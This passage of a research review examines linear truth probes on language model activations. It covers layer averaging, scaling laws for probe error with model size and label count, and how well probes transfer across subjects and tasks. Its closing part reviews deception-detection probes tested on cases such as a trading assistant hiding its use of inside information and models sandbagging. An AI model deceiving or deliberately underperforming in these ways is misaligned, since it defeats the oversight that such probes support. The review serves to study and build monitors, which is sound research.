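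Averaging scores across layers helps more when the layers make different mistakes. Suppose each of six layers has an AUROC of 0.80, with scores that follow bell-shaped distributions of equal width. The average has an AUROC of 0.98 if the layers' errors are independent, but only 0.82 if the errors of any two layers have a correlation of 0.8. Neighboring layers make many of the same errors, so averaging six widely spaced layers probably works better than averaging six adjacent ones.

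Averaging doesn't correct a probe that has learned the wrong property. In Llama-3.1-8B, 30% of the depth is about layer 10, where a probe trained on plain statements still gets negated ones backwards. That probe has a low training loss, so the 0.6 rule would keep it, and it would move the average toward the wrong answer on negated statements. The training data therefore need to include negated statements, even if probes on later layers could classify them correctly without that training.

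A probe can also learn the weights for all layers together, which lets it subtract one layer's reading from another's. Suppose that one number in an early layer holds association, and that the most useful number in a later layer is the sum of truth and association:

| Statement | Early layer | Later layer | Later minus early |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| False, plain | −1 | −2 | −1 |
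| True, negated | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| False, negated | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On these four statements, the early layer has an AUROC of 0.5 and the later layer has 0.875, counting a tie as half. The difference between the two layers' scores separates the true statements from the false ones perfectly. Averaging the scores does not, because their sums are 3, −3, −1 and 1, which rank the false negated statement above the true one.

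### Last-token or all-layer probe

Learning weights for every layer requires more labels. On Qwen2.5-7B, Wu and Wei compared a last-token probe with 3,584 weights to an all-layer probe with 100,352, which is 3,584 for each of the model's 28 layers. The all-layer probe scores every token, smooths the scores along the text, and uses the highest as the example's score. In their data a high score means "false", so the probe can detect a falsehood at whichever token it becomes apparent.

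On Qwen2.5-32B, the last-token probe had a lower error than the all-layer probe when both had fewer than about 9,100 labels from the truth data. With more labels, the all-layer probe was better. Based on the smaller models in the family, Wu and Wei had predicted that this change would happen at 9,300 labels.

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's advantage over the last-token probe was much larger for small models. On the 0.5B model, the all-layer probe had an error of 0.18, compared with about 0.26 for the last-token probe. On the 72B model, the errors were 0.056 and about 0.06. The small model may spread its knowledge over more layers and tokens, or there may just be more error for a bigger probe to remove.

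The crossing point also depends on the model and the task, so 10,000 labels is only a rough threshold. Wu and Wei tested several rules for choosing a probe on 200 random combinations of model and number of labels, across truth and five other tasks. They counted a choice as good if the chosen probe had the lower error or came within 0.005 of it. Always choosing the all-layer probe was good 61% of the time, and choosing the last-token probe below 10,000 labels and the all-layer probe above was good 68% of the time. Predicting both error curves from smaller models in the same family raised this to 82%, and the wrong choices added only 0.006 to the error on average.

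These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of reading more layers, because the all-layer probe also reads more tokens. With 10,000 labels on the 32B model, combining the last 64 tokens lowered the error by 0.025, while the all-layer probe did about as well as the last-token probe. If both tests used the same last-token baseline, a single-layer probe that read many tokens would have beaten the all-layer probe. For plain facts, it may be worth adding tokens before adding layers.

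It's unclear how far this applies to harder statements. All 37 of Wu and Wei's sentence templates are plain claims such as "X was born in Y", with no negation or counting. Reading more layers should help with negation if an early layer represents association and a later one represents a mixture, as in the table above. It is less likely to help with counting, because even if one layer represents the true count and another the stated count, a weighted sum of the two still puts true statements between those that overstate the count and those that understate it.

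A more flexible probe could make that comparison. The largest probe Hollinsworth and colleagues trained is a small transformer that attends first across tokens and then across layers. But if such a probe succeeded on F4, the model might have represented only which cities are in Germany, while the probe did the counting. The probe would still be adequate for a monitor that only has to flag false statements, but its success would be weak evidence about what the model believed.

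## How probe error falls with model size and number of labels

Truth probes have lower error on larger models, and the improvement is regular enough to fit with two short formulas. In Wu and Wei's experiments, doubling the size of a Qwen2.5 model lowered a well-trained probe's error by about 14%, and probes on larger models usually needed fewer labels to get close to their lowest error. The reason is less clear. Larger models have learned more facts, which could explain much of the trend even if they don't represent each learned fact more clearly.

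### Six tasks and twenty models

Wu and Wei needed datasets on which a probe starts near chance and keeps improving for a long time. They built six, each with more than a million labeled examples in minimal pairs:

| Task | What differs between the two versions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The answer in a factual statement | Served in the "Army" or the "Marine Corps" |
| Sycophancy | The claim a user makes, with which the assistant agrees | Membership of one political party or another |
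| Policy violation | The rule shown next to some content | A reply giving out card details, with a rule on privacy or one on violence |
| General harm | A few words in a request | Printing "twenty pound" notes or "stage money" notes |
| Jailbreak | The same, inside text that pushes the model to comply | A request inside a role-play script |
| Prompt injection | The same, inside data that an AI agent reads | A request inside an email |

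In the last three tasks, the label records whether the request is harmful. Every jailbreak example contains a jailbreak, so detecting one doesn't help the probe. In the sycophancy task, the assistant agrees with the user in both versions, so the probe has to detect whether the user's claim is false.

All 20 models are base models, without assistant training. Seven are Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. The other 13 come from the Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 families. Wu and Wei trained probes with ten label counts, from 32 to a million, and repeated each run three times with different training examples. The results below are for the all-layer probe unless stated otherwise.

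### The size law

Near a million labels, more labels help little, and the remaining error is close to the lowest that this kind of probe can reach on the model. On the truth task, this floor fell from 0.18 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.056 in the 72B model. When both axes are logarithmic, the seven errors lie close to a straight line, which means that each doubling of size multiplies the error by roughly the same factor, f. If a model with 1 billion parameters has an error of A, a model with N billion is log₂ N doublings away, so its error is

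E(N) = A f^(log₂ N) = A N^(−α), where α = −log₂ f

This is a power law. The fit for truth gives A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, so f is 0.86. The formula predicts an error of 0.17 for the 0.5B model and 0.059 for the 72B model, and all seven models are within 0.012 of the fitted line. Halving the error takes between four and five doublings of model size, or a model roughly 25 times as large.

### The label law

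A probe with no training examples has an error of 0.5. As labels accumulate, the error falls toward the model's floor, so it can be written as the floor plus whatever part of the distance from 0.5 the probe hasn't yet covered. Wu and Wei tried six standard formulas for that part. The best of those with a single constant per model was

D₀ / (D + D₀)

where D is the number of labels and D₀ is the number that takes the probe halfway to the floor. With D₀ labels the remaining part is one half, and with nine times as many it is one tenth.

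Across the Qwen2.5 models, D₀ fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Replacing D₀ with B/√N gives a single formula for all seven:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

For truth, B is about 3,400. Labels and size enter the last term only through D√N, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to cover the same share of the distance. Here is the calculation for two models with 10,000 labels each:

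| Step | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E(N) | 0.098 | 0.059 |
| Distance from chance to the floor | 0.402 | 0.441 |
| D√N | 26,500 | 84,900 |
| Share of the distance remaining | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Predicted error | 0.144 | 0.076 |

The 72B model has a lower error floor than the 7B model, and its probe's error is closer to that floor. More labels could still lower the error by 0.046 on the 7B model, but by only 0.017 on the 72B model.

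Probes on larger models need fewer labels even though they have many more weights to fit. The all-layer probe has 21,504 weights on the 0.5B model and 655,360 on the 72B model, yet its error fell halfway to its floor with about 8,200 labels on the 0.5B model and 240 on the 72B model. A probe with more weights normally needs more examples, so the truth signal must stand out much more clearly from the rest of the larger model's activations.

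The last-token probe follows the same size law, with a factor of 0.82 per doubling of model size on Qwen2.5. Its error falls more gradually as the number of labels grows, so its label law has one more constant, g, and the remaining share becomes B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g). On Qwen2.5, g is 0.61 and B is about 300.

AUROC doesn't show how a probe would perform as an alarm, so Wu and Wei also refitted the laws to the share of positives a probe misses when its cutoff allows false alarms on 1% of negatives. The fits were about as close as before.

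### How much the constants vary

The error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and family, but at very different rates. These are the results for truth:

| Family | Number of sizes | Largest size divided by smallest | Factor per doubling | Growth needed to halve the error | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.76 | 5.5 times | 400 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.79 | 8 times | 1,300 |
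| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.86 | 25 times | 3,400 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.89 | 54 times | 2,800 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.93 | 780 times | 1,400 |

The slopes in the last rows are uncertain, because it's hard to estimate a slope from a few models of similar size. Wu and Wei checked this by fitting the size law to short runs of neighboring Qwen2.5 models. Runs of three gave values of α from 0.10 to 0.28, which correspond to factors from 0.93 to 0.82. In one pair of neighbors, the larger model had the higher error. Ministral-3 could therefore have the same underlying slope as Qwen2.5. Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 have steeper slopes than any Qwen2.5 run that covers a similar range of sizes, so those differences are probably real.

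A family with a flat slope can still be easy to read. The fitted line for Ministral-3 gives an error of about 0.095 at 3B, which Qwen2.5 reaches only at about 7B. Models from the older Qwen1.5 family had higher errors than models of similar size in any of the five main families. The floor therefore depends on how a developer trains the model as well as on its size.

The rate also depends on the task. For Qwen2.5, the constants were:

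| Task | Factor per doubling | B |
|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.75 | 110 |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 | 1,300 |
| Truth | 0.86 | 3,400 |
| Jailbreak | 0.87 | 2,100 |
| Prompt injection | 0.88 | 110 |
| Policy violation | 0.89 | 2,400 |

Truth has the highest B, so it needs the most labels relative to its floor. A probe on the 7B model reached an error of 0.15 with 330 labels for general harm and 16,000 for truth.

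### Predicting the next size

The laws are useful only if they can predict the error of a model they were not fitted to. Wu and Wei fitted the size law to at least the three smallest models in a family and predicted the error of the next larger model. Across both kinds of probe, six tasks and three families, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. A straight line extended through the errors of the two largest fitted models came within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

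A margin of 0.02 is generous when the error is only 0.06. Neighboring models also tend to have similar errors, so a fair test has to compare the size law with the assumption that each model has the same error as the previous one. Wu and Wei did this with a relative margin of 25%. The law's predictions fell within that margin 72% of the time, compared with 49% for the assumption of no change. The law therefore adds information, but its predictions are still off by more than 25% in 28% of cases.

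Predictions of the error at any number of labels, which also require the label law, came within 0.02 in only 47% of cases.

### More labels or a larger model

Suppose a team has 10,000 labels, has probed the Qwen2.5 models up to 7B, and wants a truth probe with an error of 0.13. It could collect more labels for the 7B model or move to the 14B model. Solving the label law for D gives the number of labels needed for a target error T:

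D = (B / √N) × (0.5 − T) / (T − E(N))

The second fraction grows quickly as the target approaches the floor. For the 7B model, the floor is 0.098 and the target is 0.032 above it, so the formula gives about 1,285 × 0.37 / 0.032, or roughly 15,000 labels. For the 14B model, the floor is 0.084 and the formula gives about 7,300 labels.

Wu and Wei worked through this case using only the measurements that such a team would have. Their fit predicted that the 7B model would need 14,900 labels and the 14B model 7,230. They multiplied parameters (in billions) by labels to approximate the compute needed to run the training examples through each model. This gave 113,000 for the 7B model and 107,000 for the 14B model, so the law predicts that the larger model needs less compute, and the measurements showed the same.

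The predicted costs differ by only about 6%, much less than the law's usual error, so the correct answer was partly luck. The choice would be clearer if labels were the main expense, because the team already has more than the 7,230 labels it needs for the 14B model, while the 7B model needs almost 5,000 new ones.

Wu and Wei then tested 45 cases in which one option cost at least twice as much as the other. The laws correctly predicted the cheaper option in 33 (73%). A rule of switching to the larger model once the current model's curve flattens was right in 26. A formula from research on language-model training was right in only 17. It adds separate terms for model size and number of labels, so it can't represent the fact that larger models need fewer labels.

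Teams can choose between a larger model and more labels only when the probe is used to classify text, such as deciding whether a request is harmful. A team that wants to know what a 7B model believes can't switch to the 14B model, because a probe on the 14B model would read that model's beliefs instead. The team can only collect more labels or accept the 7B model's error floor.

### Where the label law misses

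The label law fits less closely than the size law. On the truth task, its predictions were typically off by 0.030, and at most by 0.115. In the example above, it predicts an error of 0.144 for the 7B model with 10,000 labels, but the error did not fall to 0.15 until there were 16,000 labels.

Much of the error comes from the rule that D₀ equals B/√N. This table compares the rule with values of D₀ fitted separately to each Qwen2.5 model:

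| Model | Halfway point from the rule | Halfway point fitted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 4,800 | 8,200 |
| 1.5B | 2,800 | 2,000 |
| 3B | 2,000 | 980 |
| 7B | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| 14B | 910 | 850 |
| 32B | 600 | 1,400 |
| 72B | 400 | 240 |

The rule is off by a factor of about two for several models, and the 7B and 32B models each need more labels than the next smaller model. With the last-token probe, the halfway point fell with every increase in model size, so these reversals seem to come at least partly from the all-layer probe.

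The square root is also specific to Qwen2.5. When Wu and Wei fitted the power of N separately for each family, they got 0.51 for Qwen2.5, 0.64 for Qwen3.5, 0.27 for OLMo-3, 0.16 for Gemma-4 and 0.11 for Ministral-3. In the last two families, size hardly changes how many labels the probe needs to get halfway. A single power fitted to all five families was 0.47, so the square root is a reasonable average across them. Letting the power vary didn't noticeably improve predictions for new models.

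### Limits on how far the floor can fall

The size law has no constant term, so it implies that error approaches zero as models grow. Measured error can't do that if some of the labels are wrong. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, derived how wrong labels change a measured AUROC. If a random share r of the labels in each group is wrong, their result becomes

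measured error = (1 − 2r) × true error + r

If 1% of labels are wrong, true errors of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 give measured errors of 0.049, 0.030 and 0.020. The true error halves each time, but the measured error falls by 40% and then by 33%. On a logarithmic plot, a straight line for the true error would become a curve for the measured error, levelling off at 0.01.

Wu and Wei tested whether the error levels off by fitting formulas that include a constant. The best-fitting constant was zero for five of the six tasks and at most 0.002 for policy violation. The fit didn't allow negative constants, so zero means only that they found no sign of leveling off within the range they tested, not that the labels are perfect.

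The general harm data show that doubtful labels don't always put a floor under the measured error. A check of those pairs flagged 5.26% of them, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. Random mistakes at that rate would keep the measured error above about 0.026, but the fitted line for this task falls to about 0.009 at 72B. Either most of the flagged labels are right, or the probe has learned to predict which request was written to be the harmful one. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the requests and may have left regular patterns in their wording.

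The test examples also resemble the training examples. The truth and sycophancy tests use kinds of fact that are missing from the training set, but the training and test examples all come from Wikidata5M and follow short templates. The other four tasks separate training and test data less strictly. The roughly 520,000 general harm pairs came from about 180,000 requests, and the split only keeps the two halves of a pair together, so different rewrites of one request could appear in both sets. The error floors therefore apply to text much like the training data, and a probe could do worse on other text.

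It is also unclear what N should be for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. Its truth error with the last-token probe was 0.044. The Qwen3.5 line gives an error of 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion. The measured error is between these values and closer to the first, so the N that matches it is between the total and active parameter counts. A Gemma-4 mixture-of-experts model gave a similar result.

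### Does the trend reflect knowledge or readability?

If larger models know more, their truth probes should improve even if size has no effect on how clearly a model represents each fact.

There is strong evidence that larger models know more. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Across 16 models with 1B to 405B parameters, recall improved with both model size and the amount of published work on the topic. In three of the four model families, a model ten times as large scored 0.22 to 0.24 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier study by Kandpal and colleagues in which accuracy on rare facts also rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size.

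Differences in knowledge alone could produce the entire Qwen2.5 trend. If a model represents everything it knows perfectly and guesses at random about the rest, as in the earlier example with partial knowledge, probe error is half the square of the share of facts it doesn't know. An error of 0.18 then means that the 0.5B model doesn't know 60% of the facts, and an error of 0.056 means that the 72B model doesn't know 33%. The share of known facts would therefore rise from 40% to 67%, or about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, which is slower than the growth in recall that Smith and colleagues measured. Naming real references is a different task from recognizing a true statement, but the comparison shows that the explanation is plausible.

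Another possible reason larger models need fewer labels is that they have learned more facts. When a model hasn't learned whether a training statement is true, its activation contains nothing that matches the label, so the example only adds noise to the probe's training. If the 0.5B model hasn't learned most of the facts, most of its labels don't help train the probe.

"Knowledge" here has to include educated guesses. One test pair is about whether the original language of *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar* is Hindi or Korean. A model that has never seen the title can guess from the sound of the words, and a larger model is probably better at this.

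*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) supports the idea that true and false statements are easier to separate in small models when the model has learned the relevant facts. The AUROC for separating them was 0.795 on Counterfact, where the model had often learned the fact, and 0.656 on TruthfulQA. True and false statements overlapped when the model hadn't learned the fact. But the datasets also differ in wording and subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge.

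Other results suggest that knowledge of facts isn't the only cause. In Wu and Wei's data, probe error fell faster with model size for general harm than for truth. Recognizing a harmful request rarely depends on knowing obscure facts, but it does depend on understanding the request, which may also improve with size.

Training a model as an assistant also lowered the error. Wu and Wei compared the base and assistant versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models, using the last-token probe with 100,000 labels. The assistant versions had 13% to 40% less error. Assistant training probably adds few facts about who married whom or where someone was born, so the model's beliefs seem to have become easier to read. Some of the drop in error may come from the chat formatting, since the probe reads a formatting token that appears far more often in an assistant's training than in a base model's.

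*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of OLMo 2 models, comes closer to holding exposure to the facts constant, because its questions came from text that the researchers had confirmed was in the models' training data. On questions from academic text, accuracy rose from 76% in the 7B model to 83% in the 32B model, while a linear probing score fell from 80% to 71%. On questions from web text, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% and the probing score fell from 83% to 78%.

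This result, which might suggest that larger models are harder to read once they have all seen the facts, depends on the method. With five worked examples in the prompt, the probing score on web questions rose from 82% to 85%. Azaria and Mitchell's nonlinear classifier also did better on the 32B model than on the 7B model for both kinds of text. With only three models, the safest conclusion is that probes don't reliably improve with size when exposure to the facts is the same.

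### An experiment that would separate them

Wu and Wei's appendices don't directly test whether the trend comes from differences in what the models know. The closest evidence is from the sycophancy dataset, which keeps only facts that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct judged correctly. If every model knew all of those facts, a trend caused only by knowledge differences should disappear. Instead, the trend was steeper, with error multiplied by 0.75 per doubling, compared with 0.86 for truth.

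The filter probably didn't work, which weakens this evidence for readability. Guessing could produce the earlier pass rate of about one pair in eight. A model that ignored the statements and said "yes" at random 85% of the time would accept the true statement and reject the false one in about 13% of pairs (0.85 × 0.15). Most of the pairs that passed the filter could therefore be lucky guesses.

Small models can be very biased toward one answer even when their activations contain the right one. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B was tested on whether statements were valid and answered "yes" in all 1,200 trials, although the correct answer was "no" in half of them. A filter based on these yes-or-no answers would have detected no knowledge in the model, but a probe on the same model had an AUROC of 0.964.

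Open questions make a better filter, because a model is unlikely to name the right birthplace by chance. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) drew eight answers per fact from each model. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the valid answers were correct, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. An experiment on readability could use the same method:

1. **Test every model on every fact.** Put the question in open form and draw eight answers. Base models will need a few worked examples in the prompt.
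2. **Keep the facts that all sizes know.** This requires a large collection, because most facts were unknown to every model in that study, even among the most popular tenth. The truth dataset has about 576,000 pairs, so about 5,800 would remain even if the smallest model knew only 1% of them.
3. **Match how firmly the models know them.** A small model that gives six correct answers out of eight may have a weaker belief than a large one that gives eight. Comparing only facts with eight correct answers from every model reduces this problem.
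4. **Train and test the probes on these facts.** Use the same statements and the same number of labels for every size.
5. **Repeat the test on facts that no model knows.** Error there should stay near 0.5. If it falls with size, the larger models are guessing from names or other clues in the text.

The filter would discard some facts that a model represents but doesn't output. *Inside-Out* (2025) scored answers with a probe and with the model's output probabilities, then compared how well each method ranked right answers above wrong ones. Across three models, the probe found 40% more knowledge on average than the output probabilities did. Losing those facts would make the test set smaller and easier, but every model would still represent the remaining facts.

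Probe error on the shared facts should be about the same at every model size if knowledge explains the whole trend, but it should keep falling if larger models also represent their knowledge more clearly. Comparing the slope on the shared facts with the slope of 0.86 per doubling on all facts would then show how much of the improvement comes from readability.

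## Whether probes carry over to new subjects better in larger models

Wu and Wei's size law describes probes tested on text much like their training data. Probes on larger models also seem to carry over better from one kind of simple factual statement to another, such as from number comparisons to Spanish translations. Researchers have not found such a trend for unfamiliar wording, new writing styles or deception, and in a few tests probes carried over less well in larger models.

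### Why transfer is the harder test

A probe can correctly classify new examples of a familiar kind by detecting something other than truth. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on statements like "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four", with numbers between 51 and 99. The classifiers used only the words and letter sequences in the statements, without a language model, and were right about 99% of the time on new ones. A phrase like "than fifty" is a strong sign that a "larger than" statement is true, because most numbers in the set are larger than fifty-something. In "smaller than" statements, the same phrase is a sign that the statement is false, and the classifier trained on "larger than" got all of them wrong.

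A probe's 99% accuracy on new examples of the same kind is therefore weak evidence that a model represents truth. A probe that also works on "smaller than" statements and on Spanish vocabulary can't be relying on that clue. The more two kinds of text differ, the fewer features separate true from false in both.

Failed transfer is harder to interpret because, as with negated statements, a probe can rank a new kind of text backwards even when the activations still contain a readable truth signal. A probe trained on "larger than" statements may mostly detect whether the first number is larger. It would then score "smaller than" statements backwards, since they are false when the first number is larger. If the probe is trained on both kinds of statement, that feature no longer predicts truth, so the probe relies on the truth signal instead.

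*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also concludes, from experiments with deceptive contexts, that a below-chance score alone doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth. A better test for a general truth direction is to train a probe on several kinds of text and test it on another.

### From numbers to Spanish words

The claim that truth becomes linear as models grow comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023, revised 2024). They wrote template statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger or smaller. They also added "not" to the city and Spanish statements, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". For further tests, they used three collections of more varied claims from earlier research.

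They chose easy statements that the models very likely understood, so differences in knowledge should matter less than in Wu and Wei's data. They also removed some shortcuts. For example, they picked false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in true statements, so that ending in "China" wouldn't be a clue to whether a statement was true. In the "and" statements, each half was true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the whole statement was true half the time.

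Marks and Tegmark compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They plotted the activations for number comparisons along the two directions in which they varied most:

- In the 7B model, statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty".
- In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but "larger than" and "smaller than" did so along opposite directions.
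- In the 70B model, both kinds separated along a common direction.

The 13B plot is what we would expect if the most prominent feature were which number is larger. Marks and Tegmark concluded that small models represent surface features and larger ones more abstract concepts, possibly including truth. Such a plot can miss a truth signal that accounts for little of the variation, so the probes are a better test.

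Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison were right more than 95% of the time on Spanish translations in the 13B and 70B models, whichever probing method Marks and Tegmark used. Garg trained text-only classifiers on the same data for comparison. These are the accuracies, using difference of means for the probes:

| Training data | Test data | Text only | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
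| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Plain and negated cities | Negated Spanish words | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Plain cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The top two rows are strong evidence of a shared signal, because wording alone gives accuracy no better than chance. But the 70B model does hardly any better than the 13B model on those rows. On average across all the test sets, probes transferred better in the larger models, and the 7B model was clearly behind.

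In the other two rows, a probe trained only on "larger than" did little better than guessing on "smaller than" even at 70B, and transfer from plain to negated statements about cities got worse with model size. The choice of layer may explain the second result. Marks and Tegmark probed each model at a single layer, while Poulis and colleagues found that this transfer can go from completely reversed to successful between layers of the same model.

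### Whether the model uses the direction

Marks and Tegmark's experiment of adding truth directions to the activations, which served earlier to compare two kinds of probe, also allows a comparison of sizes. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" that the model gives for a statement about a Spanish word, averaged over many statements. They scaled each direction so that adding it once would move the average false statement to the probe's score for the average true one. Their score, the normalized indirect effect, is

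(D_changed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

For example, if D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones and 0.3 for false ones after the change, the effect is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. Subtracting the direction from true statements gives a matching score for the opposite change. The table shows both scores, with the false-to-true change first:

| Training data | Method | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
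| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.54, 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Text with no factual claim | Difference of means | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.27 |

With logistic regression, the effect averages 0.24 in the 13B model and 0.79 in the 70B model across all four sets of true and false training statements. With difference of means, the averages are 0.72 and 0.83. The 13B model therefore had a direction that strongly affected its answers, but logistic regression mostly missed it. A study using only logistic regression would have greatly overstated how much model size matters.

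The plausibility directions in the last row came from text ending in a likely or unlikely word, yet they also changed many answers. Truth and the probability of the text correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so this test can't fully separate them. At 70B, however, the plausibility direction was much worse than the truth directions at making the model treat true statements as false.

Marks and Tegmark tested only one model family at three sizes, which is too few to establish a general law.

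### Negation, "and" and "or"

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* extended the size comparison to newer models. For each of six topics, the researchers trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred successfully on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B.

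Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the older and larger Llama-2-13B, so the trend follows general capability at least as much as size. "Success" also required only an AUROC above 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

Part of the trend may come from probing some models at too early a layer. The researchers probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, about where the instruction-trained version's truth directions for plain and negated statements are at right angles. A few layers later, the same kind of transfer works well. Measuring transfer across layers for every model size would best show whether small models never form a shared direction or only form it at later layers.

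The same researchers trained probes on single statements, both plain and negated, and tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes transferred successfully on every topic, though "or" was harder on three of them. The probes also carried over to exam questions, where they generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on those questions. On trivia, 55% of the model's sampled answers were correct, compared with 64% of those the probe accepted. The researchers didn't repeat these tests on other model sizes, so the results don't show whether transfer improves in larger models.

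### New tasks

Transfer gets harder when the task changes as well as the subject. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA using LLaMA-2-7B-chat. The probe was right 82% of the time on new TruthfulQA examples but only 54% on eight other datasets, which included news summaries and story endings.

They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which covered three other tasks. Difference-of-means probes now reached 70.5% in LLaMA-2-7B-chat, 73.9% in the 13B version and 77.1% in Mistral-7B. The smaller Mistral model beat the larger LLaMA one, so size isn't the main factor here. Between the two LLaMA sizes, the models' own judgments improved more than the probes did, from 64.8% to 72.7%, so the larger model's better knowledge of the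 answers could easily explain the probes' gain of 3.4 points.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In three models with at most 8 billion parameters, probes trained on one task usually failed on others, and training on a larger mixture of tasks didn't solve the problem. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the paper interprets as separate truth directions for separate tasks. The failed transfers are better evidence for this than the cosine similarities, because a low similarity can come from an unstable method. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, two penalized regressions trained on different halves of the same data had a similarity of only 0.29.

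Results from a larger model are more mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B and found that probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, didn't carry over to those types. Probes trained on another kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28. A probe trained on all the types together worked on every dataset, so one direction could work for all of them, but training on a single type didn't reliably find it. Without the same tests on smaller models, these results can't show that size caused the successes.

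### New wording

The evidence doesn't show that large models cope better with unusual wording than small ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, reordering the words the way Yoda does in *Star Wars*, and translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so they tested whether truth was still readable rather than whether an old probe still worked.

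Probes got worse as the text became less predictable to the model. This happened even for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. A nonlinear probe did not get worse on negated statements, which suggests that older probes failed on them because of their training data.

Llama-3.1-70B was the least robust of the ten models, with a slope of −1.53 between AUROC and the measure of unpredictability, compared with −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B. These figures come from a nonlinear probe, which has many more weights to fit on the 70B model because that model's activations are longer. When Haller and colleagues asked the Llama models whether each statement was true, the larger ones were slightly more robust. The probe result is therefore weak evidence that large models represent truth less robustly, and it doesn't suggest that they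 represent it more robustly.

Two studies of rewording with fixed probes seem to contradict each other:

- *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) took an honesty direction from TruthfulQA questions in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. Its AUROC fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions. Gemma-2-9B did no better than Gemma-2-2B.
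- *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.926 for a probe on Qwen2-7B that was trained on original answers and tested on reworded answers to new questions.

The second test was much easier because most of its rewordings only added an opening such as "Simply put" to the answer. The first study's near-perfect starting score also suggests that its direction depended on something specific to the original questions.

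Changing the format seems to reduce probe performance less than changing the subject does. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied truth probes trained on plain text to statements in chat format. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.99 in Qwen3-8B. The models come from different families, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of size.

### Deception and writing style

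A deception probe classifies responses as deceptive or honest, which is different from classifying statements as true or false. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B using simple honest and deceptive examples. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a trading assistant that hides its use of inside information, and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

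A later test gave very different results. It ran the 70B model's responses through five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and trained each probe on one of three datasets: role-play, insider trading, or sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). In the Llama family, probes trained on role-play did better on new role-play examples as model size increased, with AUROCs of 0.863 at 1B, 0.908 at 3B and 0.936 at 8B. But transfer between datasets averaged an AUROC of only 0.468 across all five models. When the Llama role-play probes were tested on sandbagging, their AUROCs were 0.205, 0.221 and 0.157 at the same three sizes, so transfer did not improve steadily with size.

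Model size may not explain why transfer appears at 70B but not at 9B, because the small models were given another model's deceptive responses, which they may not represent in the same way as their own. The sandbagging responses also probably contain shortcuts, since even the 1B model separated the honest ones from the deceptive ones almost perfectly when trained on them.

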